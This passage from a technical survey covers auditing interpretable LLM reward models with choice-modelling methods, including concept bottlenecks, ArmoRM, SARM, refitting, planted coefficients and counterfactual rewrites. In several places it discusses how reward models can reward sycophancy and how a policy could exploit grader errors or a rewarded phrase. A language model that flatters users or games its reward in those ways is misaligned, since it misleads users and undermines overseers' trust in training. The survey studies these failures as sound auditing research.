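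A developer who already believes an attribute's effect is positive or negative can constrain the sign of its coefficient. Wang and colleagues write the cost coefficient as −exp(θ), which is negative for every θ. The coefficient's size can still change under this constraint. When they fitted a logit with the foundation model's predicted probabilities as an extra attribute and estimated all coefficients together, the cost coefficient went to zero, the limit of the constraint, in 16 of 50 fits, so the value of time was undefined.

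Constraining an attribute's coefficient does not prevent the network from reversing the attribute's effect. Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo, in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models*, constrain the total effect instead. They create artificial choice situations, raise one attribute slightly in each, and penalise the network when the choice probability moves in the wrong direction.

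In tests on 100 simulated datasets in which travellers always dislike longer trips and higher costs, an unconstrained network gave a negative value of time for 7.6% of cases. With a penalty weight of 100, the share was close to zero and the fit was almost unchanged. Much larger weights made the fit much worse. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, and it applies only to the situations the developer generates. For a reward model, these would be pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, which are much harder to produce than a data table with higher prices.

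Haj-Yahia and colleagues also criticise L-MNL because nothing limits the size of its neural term. Even a perfectly estimated coefficient may account for only a small part of what determines the choice.

An auditor cannot learn what annotators prefer from a sign that a developer imposed, but the sign can still be a useful property of the reward model. If a developer required that agreement with the user never raise a response's total reward, an auditor could test whether the finished model meets that requirement, and a violation would be a clear fault.

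### Double machine learning

Wang and colleagues name double machine learning as the next step for their method. It estimates the effect of one attribute while flexible models account for a list of controls, which are the other attributes to hold constant. For a finished reward model, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Train one model to predict length from the controls, and another to predict the reward from the same controls.
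2. Subtract both predictions, using models that did not train on the example in question.
3. Regress what remains of the reward on what remains of length.

Cross-fitting means predicting each example with models trained on other examples, which prevents overfitting from affecting the estimate. Wang and colleagues already use it to produce the foundation model's predictions. They still lack a method for estimating the logit's coefficients that is barely affected by small errors in the flexible models.

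In the length example, controlling for quality gives the correct coefficient on length, zero, because quality predicts the reward perfectly. But the auditor now needs a measure of quality, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary. If a grader's quality scores contain random errors with a variance of 0.5, the coefficient on length rises to 0.53. With no control for quality, it returns to 1.2.

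The full text can't serve as the control because it determines length exactly, so subtracting the predicted length leaves no variation from which to estimate an effect. The controls must include everything that affects the reward and tends to accompany length, but they must not determine length. An auditor has to choose them by judgement, because the comparisons alone can't show whether the list is complete.

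## Reward models built with readable weights

Several published reward models contain weights that their developers intend people to read. How far an auditor can rely on these weights depends on what else can change the reward and whether the scores they multiply measure what their names suggest.

### Named features added to the text

The hybrid that Oprea and Bâra trained on HH-RLHF gives each response the reward

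r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h × f).

Here h is a neural network's embedding of the prompt and response, and f contains the response's length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. The first term is an ordinary reward model. The second gives each named attribute one weight, and the third adds products of attributes and embedding coordinates.

None of the four weights in φ is a total effect. The slope of the reward with respect to the toxicity score is toxicity's weight in φ plus a sum over the embedding coordinates, so it differs between responses. If the weight is −0.5 and the sum is 0.7 for a typical response, a higher toxicity score raises the reward. Because the network receives the full text, the embedding can also reflect toxicity directly, in which case the data don't determine φ at all. For these reasons, φ isn't a safe basis for any of the four audit claims.

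Oprea and Bâra do not report the fitted φ. They explain the model with SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a particular score. In one example, the word "alcohol" contributes +0.72 to the score of a preferred reply that suggests deep breathing instead of drinking, and +0.14 to the score of a rejected reply that approves of the user's drinking. These figures help explain the two scores, but an auditor can't use them to calculate a trade-off ratio between toxicity and length.

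Their comparison of different inputs is more useful.

| Inputs to the best model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 |

Oprea and Bâra attribute the combined result partly to interactions between the attributes. But the four separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, and the joint gain is only 0.10, which suggests that the attributes partly duplicate one another. This doesn't rule out interactions, because AUC is harder to raise as it approaches 1. Refitting the model without the product term would have tested for interactions more directly.

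The attribute names need checking too. The refusal detector marks 72% to 73% of both preferred and rejected responses as refusals. That seems far too high for a dataset in which many responses try to help, so the weight on "refusal" may apply to some common phrasing instead.

### Concept bottlenecks

A reward model with a concept bottleneck first scores each response on a list of named concepts, then computes the reward from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one for UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from 17 language models. The model's ten concepts include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A second network uses the prompt to compute a weight for each concept. For a given prompt, the reward is linear in the concept scores, so each weight is the total effect of its concept's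 score on the reward.

GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which response in a pair did better on each concept. Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so the researchers compared ways to choose which labels to request. Requesting the labels that should most reduce the model's uncertainty improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, but accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same either way. A bottleneck can therefore predict preferences equally well with poorly learned concepts, so its predictive accuracy is weak evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

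A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage. Laguna and colleagues train the scoring network on preferences and concept labels together, weighting the two equally. Training on preferences encourages the network to put any information that predicts choices into the scores, whether or not it relates to the named concepts.

In the running example, annotators give accuracy a coefficient of 1.0 and agreement 0.5. Suppose both attributes are either 0 or 1, and the bottleneck has a concept for accuracy but none for agreement. The network can learn

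"accuracy" score = accuracy + 0.5 × agreement

and give this score a weight of 1.0, which reproduces the annotators' utility exactly. Whenever two responses differ in accuracy, the more accurate one still has the higher score, so checking the scores against accuracy labels on those pairs reveals nothing wrong. The auditor finds no weight on agreement and reports that the reward ignores it, although agreement is worth half as much as accuracy.

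Developers can reduce leakage by training the scores on concept labels alone and freezing them before fitting the weights. The preferences then can't alter the scores, but the scores still inherit any bias in GPT-4o's labels, such as leniency towards agreeable answers.

The sizes of the weights are also uncertain. The scoring network receives the prompt, so it could double every safety score on medical questions while the other network halves the weight on safety. The reward and the order of the safety scores would stay the same. GPT-4o's labels show which response is safer but not by how much, so they only weakly constrain such changes. If the scores mean what their names suggest, the sign of a weight can still be trusted, but its size and trade-off ratios are less certain.

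### Coefficients that a network produces

Laguna and colleagues let the weights vary with the prompt because accuracy, for example, may matter more in medical advice than in a poem. Choice modellers have a similar problem with travellers who value time differently. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, use a neural network to produce the coefficients. Their model, TasteNet-MNL, has the utility

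Vᵢ = β₁(z)xᵢ₁ + β₂(z)xᵢ₂ + …

where z describes the traveller, including age and income, and the network computes each β from z. The attributes of the options never enter the network. For any one traveller the model is therefore a plain logit: each coefficient is a total effect, the trade-off ratios are exact and IIA holds.

Han and colleagues trained TasteNet-MNL on 10,000 simulated choices in which the value of time depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and products of these three variables. Two plain logits that omitted some of the products misestimated the value of time by about 10% on average, compared with 0.3% for TasteNet-MNL. For 200 new people spread evenly across the income range, the error was 1.6% for TasteNet-MNL and 10% and 14% for the two logits.

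Han and colleagues also tested TasteNet-MNL on the Swissmetro survey. It predicted 70.3% of test choices correctly, compared with 67.8% for a logit that included every product of one traveller characteristic and one attribute. Its average values of time were 17% to 26% higher than the logit's, depending on the travel mode. The researchers trust these higher values because the model predicts better. But each respondent made nine choices, and Han and colleagues split the choices at random, so most respondents probably appear in both the training and test sets. The network may have partly learned to recognise individuals from their characteristics.

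The network's last step forces the time coefficients to be negative for every traveller, so their sign is not evidence of what travellers prefer.

Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, extend the approach to decision trees and describe versions where the coefficients, the intercepts or both depend on the person. An intercept is the part of an option's utility that does not depend on its attributes, and TasteNet-MNL's network can produce intercepts too. On large datasets of real choices, a model in which only the intercepts depended on the person performed best by a small margin. Reward models can't benefit in the same way, because an intercept that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared.

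### ArmoRM and its hidden verbosity coefficient

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, an early reward model with prompt-dependent weights. ArmoRM learned from ratings in eight datasets to score each response on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gating network uses the prompt to set one weight for each attribute. The researchers froze the scores before training the gate, so the gate's training can't cause leakage.

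The gate's weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so some apparent findings come from the design. An attribute that annotators dislike can't get a negative gate weight. If the weight on safety rises, the total weight on the other attributes must fall, even if annotators care about them as much as before.

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a gate with no negative weights cannot correct for this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score before applying the gate. Suppose the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness, and the multiples are 0.5 and 0.3. The reward is

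0.6 × (helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity) + 0.4 × (correctness − 0.3 × verbosity)

= 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.42 × verbosity.

Verbosity has a gate weight of zero but a coefficient of −0.42, which the auditor can find only by multiplying out the formula. The researchers choose each multiple so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. As with orthogonalisation, padding a particular response can still change its reward even when the correlation across the dataset is zero.

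Laguna and colleagues point out that some of ArmoRM's attributes have repeated definitions. If two scores both measure helpfulness, the gate can divide the weight between them, and helpfulness will look less important than it is. They also criticise the lack of evaluation of the individual attributes. *reward-lens* (2026) introduces software for tracing scores through a reward model's layers. It finds that the layer at which ArmoRM's preference emerges varies widely between pairs, but this does not test whether the gate weights are accurate.

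### Auditing a function instead of a number

When a network produces the coefficients, the auditor has to examine a function, and averaging its output can be misleading. Suppose half the prompts are medical questions, half ask for poems, and the weights are as follows.

| Prompts | Weight on accuracy | Weight on agreement | Agreement ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
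| Poems | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Average weights | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The average weights match the running example, but a trade-off ratio of 0.5 is wrong for every prompt. An auditor should instead report how the ratio varies across the prompts that the language model will receive, and look at the prompts where it is most extreme.

Han and colleagues propose inspecting such a function by taking one traveller, changing only the income, and plotting the estimated value of time. They acknowledge that without the true values, it takes expert knowledge to judge whether the curve is credible. On the simulated data, they also regressed the network's coefficients on the travellers' characteristics and products of those characteristics. This recovered most of the true formula, but one of the smaller terms came out at 0.018 instead of 0.05. They had written the formula themselves, so they knew which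 products to include, but an auditor of real preferences would not.

An auditor could add the user's nationality to a prompt and see whether the reward model's weights change. Nationality would cancel in a plain logit, but in this model it could reduce the weight on accuracy for some users. To claim that nationality has no effect, an auditor would have to check both the weights and the attribute scores across many prompts, since the two networks that produce them both receive the prompt.

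### Features named after training

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that doesn't require a list of concepts. SARM applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations halfway through a language model. In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model, this gives about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its weight. Afterwards, GPT-4o names each feature based on passages that activate it.

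Only the weighted features contribute to the reward, so each weight is exactly the total effect of its feature's activation. The names describe the features much less precisely. A feature labelled as ethical considerations, which has a positive weight, also activates on a routine offer to answer further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The examples for a feature labelled derogatory and offensive include a mild joke about sausages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not match the concepts people want.

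Preference training can also change what activates a feature, because it freezes the autoencoder but updates the language model's layers below it. GPT-4o names the features after this training, but only from the passages in one test dataset, so rarely active features may get no name. An auditor who finds no feature for nationality therefore can't conclude that the reward ignores nationality.

Some weights matter less than they seem to, because only the difference in a feature's activation between two responses affects which one scores higher. A feature for mathematical content, for example, is probably active in both responses to a mathematics question, so its contribution largely cancels.

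Zhang and colleagues tested one weight by multiplying it by a constant. They chose the weight of the feature whose activation best separated preferred from rejected responses to safety questions. Rewards rose for preferred responses to safety questions in another benchmark, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, because changing one weight can only affect responses that activate its feature. The experiment shows that the feature is active mainly on the intended responses, but not whether it represents safety or just the wording of a polite refusal. The comparison group also mixes rejected answers to safety questions with every answer to other questions, so a rise in rewards for unsafe answers would be hard to see.

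### Rewards built from written principles

The reward that Gaebler and colleagues built from Anthropic's constitution is a fixed weighted sum of grades for 89 behaviours. The graders are language models that aren't trained on the preference rankings, so fitting the weights can't leak information from the rankings into the grades. The graders can still make errors, but an auditor can read the definition of each behaviour and check the grades against it.

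The researchers also designed the behaviours so that their weights would be easy to interpret. An early version had a single score for political balance, which could not distinguish a response that argued both sides from one that argued neither. They replaced it with separate scores for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments.

The fitted weights describe the reward exactly, but they describe the preferences behind it less reliably. Gaebler and colleagues estimated 89 weights from 800 rankings, and many of the behaviours overlap. The positive weight on sycophancy with Gemma might therefore partly reflect a related behaviour.

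They also tested how changing a weight affects a language model. For each setting of the weights, they selected the highest-scoring response to every prompt from a fixed set of candidates. They then trained a language model on these responses and measured its behaviour on new prompts. When they shifted weight from liberal to conservative arguments, all three models moved to the political right, including on topics absent from training, such as abortion and guns. The shift had little effect on how harmful the responses were.

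Raising the weights on four helpfulness behaviours made the models more helpful but also more harmful, although the weights on harm had not changed. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen requests for which the more helpful response was also the less safe one. But it shows that even a correct coefficient is not enough to predict how training will change an attribute, since that attribute may be correlated with others in the available responses.

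Another experiment tested whether leaving a feature out of the reward keeps the trained model from learning it. The researchers altered preferences between job recommendations so that more of the preferences favored recommendations matching gender stereotypes. Language models trained with opaque reward models then made more stereotypical recommendations, while those trained with the linear reward changed little. The linear reward includes a score for treating people differently because of their gender, but that score does not record who benefits, so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

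The comparison somewhat favours the linear reward. The opaque models trained on 400 altered pairs, while the linear reward used 200 of those pairs plus unaltered rankings from three other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can enter through a correlated behaviour, so an attribute that is not on the list may still have an effect. They did not test reinforcement learning, which searches for high-scoring responses much harder than selection from a fixed set does and could exploit the graders' mistakes.

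### Accuracy against opaque reward models

Three of these projects compare a readable model directly with an opaque one.

| Readable model | Opaque model | Measure | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text plus four attributes | The same model with text only | AUC on HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| ArmoRM | The Bradley–Terry model it was built from | RewardBench score | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | Skywork, 7.5 billion parameters | RewardBench 2 score | 73.6 | 71.8 |

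Readable weights did not reduce overall accuracy in any of these comparisons, but the gains may have other causes. The first hybrid keeps the whole text model and adds inputs to it. ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings, which contain more information than a choice between two responses. Its advantage came mainly from difficult chat questions and reasoning, but on ordinary chat it scored 96.9, below the opaque model's 99.4. On the later RewardBench 2, it scores 66.5, well below Skywork.

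SARM provides the best evidence that a readable structure can help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The benefit is not uniform, however, since SARM scores lower than Skywork on safety (91.3 versus 94.2).

Laguna and colleagues mainly compare ways to choose concept labels. Gaebler and colleagues report agreement with opaque reward models instead of accuracy. They also fitted a version of their reward in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, this version's rank correlations with opaque models were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen, nearly as high as without the constraint. Gaebler and colleagues caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, since opaque models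 may themselves reward sycophancy.

### No published model with readable cross-effects found

These reward models all score each response separately, so none has cross-effects. The product term in Oprea and Bâra's hybrid combines a response's attributes with its own text, not with the rival response. A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no reward model that adds learned cross-effects to a linear utility in named attributes. General preference models do learn cross-effects, but from unnamed embedding coordinates. LMSYS's measure of length is a cross-effect in a named attribute, but its formula is fixed in advance.

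A developer could build such a model quite easily for a short list of attributes. The utility gap between responses A and B would be

β·(x_A − x_B) + Σ k_pq (x_Ap x_Bq − x_Aq x_Bp),

where the sum runs over every pair of attributes p and q. With the four attributes in Oprea and Bâra's hybrid, this has four coefficients and six cross-effects, and ordinary logistic regression can fit all ten. If p is accuracy and q is length, k_pq is how much the weight on one response's accuracy rises for each extra unit of length in its rival. With 89 behaviours there would be thousands of cross-effects, so the developer would need a penalty or a shorter list. As in the linear context logit, the coefficients in β would depend on the zero point of each attribute.

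## Testing the coefficients before relying on them

An auditor can test a hybrid model's coefficients in five ways: measure how much of the utility comes from the linear part, refit the model, generate synthetic data with known coefficients, edit single attributes of real responses, and repeat the measurements on responses from a language model trained on the reward. The first test takes minutes on a finished model, while the last requires a training run or something close to it.

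### The linear part's share of the utility

Haj-Yahia and colleagues rightly object that nothing limits the size of a hybrid's neural term. To see how much the linear part, V, contributes, the auditor takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and compares the variance of their difference in V with the variance of their difference in total utility.

The raw comparison can give absurd results when the network also responds to the named attributes. The earlier hybrid has a coefficient of −3 on length and a network that computes 2 × quality + 3 × length, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6. The network's length term cancels the linear part, so the total utility is 2 × quality. The linear part has a variance of 9 and the total utility has a variance of 4, which makes the linear part's share 225%.

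*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by regressing the whole reward on the named attributes. As with orthogonalisation, this leaves a remainder uncorrelated with all of them, so the variances of the linear part and the remainder add up to the total. In the length example, the linear part becomes 1.2 × length with a variance of 1.44, and the remainder has a variance of 2.56. The linear share is 36%, so the coefficients leave most of the variation in reward between responses unexplained.

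A low share means that the coefficients do not summarise the reward, although an individual coefficient may still have the right sign. A high share can miss a large but rare effect. Suppose the difference in the linear part between two responses has a variance of 4, and the network adds 3 to any response containing a phrase that appears, independently of the named attributes, in 1% of responses. The phrase adds only 0.18 to the variance of the difference, which leaves the linear part with a share of 96%. A language model trained on this reward could still learn to use the phrase in every response.

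The share also can't separate an attribute's direct effect from the effect of whatever accompanies it. In the length example, length gets the whole 36%, although padding a response doesn't change its reward.

### Refitting the model

The seed is a number that sets a neural network's random starting weights and the random order in which it processes the training data. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that changing only the seed changed, on average, 40% to 60% of the units that looked most important to a network's decisions. Those units were not coefficients, but *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018) lists non-identification and sensitivity to training settings among the known problems of neural choice models.

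An auditor should therefore refit the hybrid with several seeds, network sizes and penalties, and record each attribute's total effect as well as its coefficient. Suppose three refits predict choices equally well and give these results for agreement:

| Refit | Coefficient | Added by the network per unit | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| New seed | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
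| Larger network | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The coefficient changes sign from one fit to the next, but the total effect stays the same. The split between the network and the linear part is therefore arbitrary, and the auditor should report only the total. If the total also varied, the data or the training procedure would not be good enough to support any claim about agreement.

The standard errors from a single fit, such as ResLogit's, do not include the variation between seeds and network sizes. Changing the seed does not change the comparisons, so the auditor should also resample prompts or annotators.

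A coefficient can also be misleading even when it stays the same across refits. With a light penalty on the network's output, every refit of the length example would give a coefficient of about 1.2, because the penalty always leads to the same split. Refitting can show that the choice between equally good models was arbitrary, but it can't detect a bias that all of those models share.

### Planting known coefficients

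The true coefficients behind real preference data are unknown, so an auditor can test the usual fitting procedure on simulated data. The auditor chooses coefficients, simulates choices from them, and checks whether the procedure recovers them. It also helps to fit a model with the correct formula, to measure how much error comes from noisy choices alone. When Han and colleagues did this for TasteNet-MNL, the average error in the value of time was 0.5% for the correct logit and 0.3% for TasteNet-MNL, so the network added no visible error beyond that caused by noisy choices.

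Nowak (2026) applies this test on a very large scale in *AllotNet*. AllotNet is a choice model for judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid first. It has eight sets of linear coefficients, called experts, each covering seven ethical criteria and eight other features of an option. A gating network mixes the experts according to the participant's background, and a small neural residual adds a correction.

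The residual receives the same features as the experts, so it could take over their effects. To discourage this, Nowak multiplies the residual's output by 0.3, penalizes its weights about 33 times as strongly as the experts', and keeps the residual switched off for the first two of six passes through the data.

Nowak fixed the preferences of a synthetic population before training and hid them from the model. The population had eight types of people, regional differences and deliberate biases, such as favouring one's own group, and it produced about 98 million usable choices. AllotNet passed all 16 checks that Nowak specified in advance. It ranked the seven criteria in the right order of importance. The cosine similarity between the weights it recovered and those built into the population was 0.997, where 1 means the two sets of weights are proportional.

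Only five of the 16 checks test AllotNet's coefficients. One of those five tests a regional difference, and it passed even though the model exaggerated the planted effect, because the check set only a minimum. Of the other 11, one compares ordinary logit fits, one tests whether the model can sort people into their types, and one checks how many simulated sessions were completed. Seven test separate components, such as a planner that spends an aid budget, and the last repeats the earlier checks on a later version.

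A cosine of 0.997 also allows large errors in individual weights. Even after the best rescaling, the error vector could be about 8% as long as the vector of planted weights, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. If a criterion's weight were a tenth of the planted vector's length and most of the error fell on it, the estimate could be wrong by over 70%. Nowak is withholding the values for individual criteria until August 2030 so that future participants don't learn how the study scores their answers. Until then, readers can't check the size of any particular weight or any trade-off ratio.

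The test was also easy, as Nowak acknowledges. The simulated people valued the criteria linearly and came in eight types, which matches AllotNet's eight linear experts. The residual therefore had little to learn about the criteria, and the result doesn't show whether the coefficients would stay accurate if the residual had more to learn about them. The residual also scores each option separately, so AllotNet has no cross-effects to test.

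All the training runs used one seed. The later versions started from the first version's weights, so their near-identical results are not independent refits.

Nowak has not yet fitted the model to any real judgements. The study's website had collected only 206 responses, all from 12 people testing it before launch, and Nowak excludes them. Nowak cites a rule of thumb of 50 observations per network weight, which would mean about 118,000 observations for the residual's 2,353 weights. The real study should yield several thousand comparisons in each group of participants. Nowak concludes that this is too few to estimate the residual, and plans to compare AllotNet with a mixed logit suited to small samples.

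For a reward model, a more demanding test would keep the real responses and their attribute scores, and simulate only the choices. The auditor would use as many comparisons as the real dataset contains and plant at least these features:

- an unnamed attribute correlated with a named one
- a cross-effect, if the model has them
- an attribute with no effect, to see how often the procedure finds one anyway
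- a small but real effect, to see how often the procedure misses it

The planted answer has to be a total effect. If the auditor plants 0.5 for agreement in the linear part and another 0.6 in the neural part, and the network can detect agreement, the data depend only on the sum, 1.1. Failing to recover 0.5 would then not show that the method is flawed. Successful recovery shows that the method works when preferences resemble the simulation, but the auditor still has to argue that real preferences do.

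### Editing one attribute

The most direct way to test a coefficient is to change its attribute and measure how the reward changes. To test the coefficient on agreement with the user, for example, the auditor rewrites a response so that its agreement rises by one unit and nothing else changes, then scores both versions with the full model.

In the running example, agreement has a coefficient of 0.5. If the edit raises the reward by 1.1, the network supplies the other 0.6, so the coefficient has the right sign but accounts for only 45% of the effect. Suppose a similar edit to accuracy raises the reward by 1.0, as its coefficient predicts. The trade-off ratio of agreement to accuracy is then 1.1 instead of 0.5, so a response can lose 1.1 units of accuracy for each unit of agreement it gains and keep the same score.

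In a model with cross-effects, editing one response can also change its rival's utility. If the edit raises response A's utility by 1.1 and lowers response B's by 0.2, the gap between them widens by 1.3. The auditor should therefore measure the gap against several rivals, unless the model has passed the triangle test, in which case one score per response is enough.

An average over prompts can hide important differences between them. For each prompt, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average reward for agreeing with a user's misconception with the average reward for correcting it. Agreement earned more on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. An auditor who averaged over every prompt could find that correction earns a higher reward overall and miss the incentive to flatter on those prompts. The auditor should report how the effect varies across prompts and read the ones where it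 is largest.

Some attributes can't change alone. For example, a response can't agree with a user who is wrong and remain accurate. An edit that gains one unit of agreement and loses one of accuracy should change V by 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so comparing the change in reward with the agreement coefficient alone would be a mistake. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* gives a parallel example from transport, where raising people's income while holding car ownership fixed has a different effect from raising their income and letting some of them buy cars. An auditor could restrict the edits to matters of opinion to isolate agreement, or include false beliefs to learn what the reward encourages when the two attributes conflict.

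### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

A language model can rewrite thousands of responses cheaply, but it tends to change more than the auditor asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors while rewriting movie reviews for another purpose. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typing errors, the measured effect of the edit includes the effect of correcting them.

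Their remedy is to rewrite the response twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose the rewriter always adds polish worth 0.3, and the true effect of agreement is 1.1:

| Version | Agreement | Extra polish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | No | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | 1 | Yes | 3.4 |
| Second rewrite | 0 | Yes | 2.3 |

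Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.4, so the auditor would conclude that the coefficient shows 36% of the effect instead of 45%. Both rewrites contain the extra polish, so comparing them gives the correct 1.1. If the original had agreed with the user and the rewriter had made it disagree, comparing the original with a single rewrite would have given 0.8, which is too low.

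Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect: whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and both its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added more errors, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

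Another test measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to whether a review is positive. Comparing long reviews with short ones gave an effect that grew as the share of long reviews that were positive increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On real reward models, simple comparisons of responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double-rewriting correction did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long responses may come from these simple comparisons. In a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce length bias, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

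The proof that the method is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to all other effects. Rewrites that change agreement could easily violate the first assumption, if the rewriter adds compliments when making a response agree and caveats when making it disagree. The second assumption excludes interactions, which are one of the main reasons for adding a neural term.

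An auditor can partly check the first assumption by scoring both rewrites on the other named attributes. If the agreeing rewrites are 50 words longer on average, and length has a total effect of 0.2 per hundred words, then 0.1 of the apparent effect of agreement comes from length. The rewrites can still differ on unnamed attributes, so someone also has to read a sample of them.

### Responses from a trained language model

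A reward model's developers usually audit it on responses that existed before training. Training then produces new responses selected for high scores, and the network may matter more for these. Suppose the coefficient on agreement is 0.5 and the neural term is 0.6 times the square of agreement. Raising agreement from 0 to 1 increases the reward by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.5 + 0.6 × (9 − 4) = 3.5, and the coefficient accounts for only 14% of that. If annotators rarely saw responses with an agreement score above 1, earlier tests would not have revealed how much the network contributes at higher scores.

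The auditor should therefore train a language model on the reward, collect its responses, and repeat the measurements of the linear share and the edits. A version that needs less compute is best-of-N sampling, which generates many responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Lamparth and colleagues show that tests on the original responses aren't enough. If an attribute's coefficient in their regression is zero before training, it will generally be non-zero on the trained model's responses. They also prove that no score computed only from the original responses can establish whether removing a bias from a reward has worked, even if the true quality of every audited response is known. In their construction, four cases have identical audit data and differ only in the language model at the start of training. Training succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds but increases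 another bias in the second, and fails in the other two.

They demonstrated the problem by giving length an explicit negative coefficient. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a Skywork reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Average result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
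| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The coefficient on length had the intended sign, and the responses became shorter. But the language model also became more confident and less accurate. The length penalty caused this, because confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in training without it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. An auditor who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

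Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two starting language models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias without causing another problem. The full test covers only the attributes the auditor measures and the amount of training done. Longer training could produce responses on which the network behaves differently.

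### Attribution and causal importance

*reward-lens* tests whether an auditor can avoid edits by splitting a reward into exact contributions and reading off the largest, using two widely used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The final score is a weighted sum of what the network's layers add to its internal state, so each of 64 components has an exact contribution to the difference in score between two responses. To measure a component's causal importance, the software replaces its activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, reruns the network and records the change in reward.

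The two rankings of components differed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a helpfulness example, a component in Skywork's last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.3 points. Late components affect the score directly, while early ones influence every later calculation. The evidence is limited because each model was tested on only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety.

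The result only partly applies to named attributes, because a network's layers feed into one another and attributes need not. In an L-MNL, the two measures agree for an option's own utility because each coefficient is a total effect. The gap can reappear when the network takes the full text as input, since editing the text to change agreement then changes the network's input too, much as replacing an early component changes everything after it. The linear part's contribution is still an exact term in the sum, but it no longer predicts the result of the edit.

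Another experiment in *reward-lens* seems to support linear summaries more. The software finds an internal direction that separates agreeing responses from disagreeing ones, then adds different amounts of it to the network's state. Skywork's reward rose in an almost perfectly straight line as the amount increased. However, across all six concepts tested on Skywork, the slope was nearly proportional to how closely the concept's direction matched the score head's weights. This would happen if the software added the direction close to the score head, where a straight line is almost guaranteed.

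Direct tests on responses also gave the opposite result. Skywork strongly penalised sycophantic responses, although the tests used only two pairs. An internal direction labelled "agreement" can therefore raise the reward even when flattering the user does not.

Removing a direction named after an attribute does not reliably remove the attribute's effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed such a direction, for agreement, from five reward models and measured how often a model that would otherwise choose the correct answer switched to a wrong one the user suggested. For one Skywork model, the rate on BigBench questions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. For a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on one set of questions but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on another.

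### Which tests each claim needs

The table sets out what an auditor would need to find before making each kind of audit claim.

| Test | Sign | Size | Trade-off ratio | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear share | Not needed | High, if the claim is that the coefficients summarise the reward | Not needed | Not needed |
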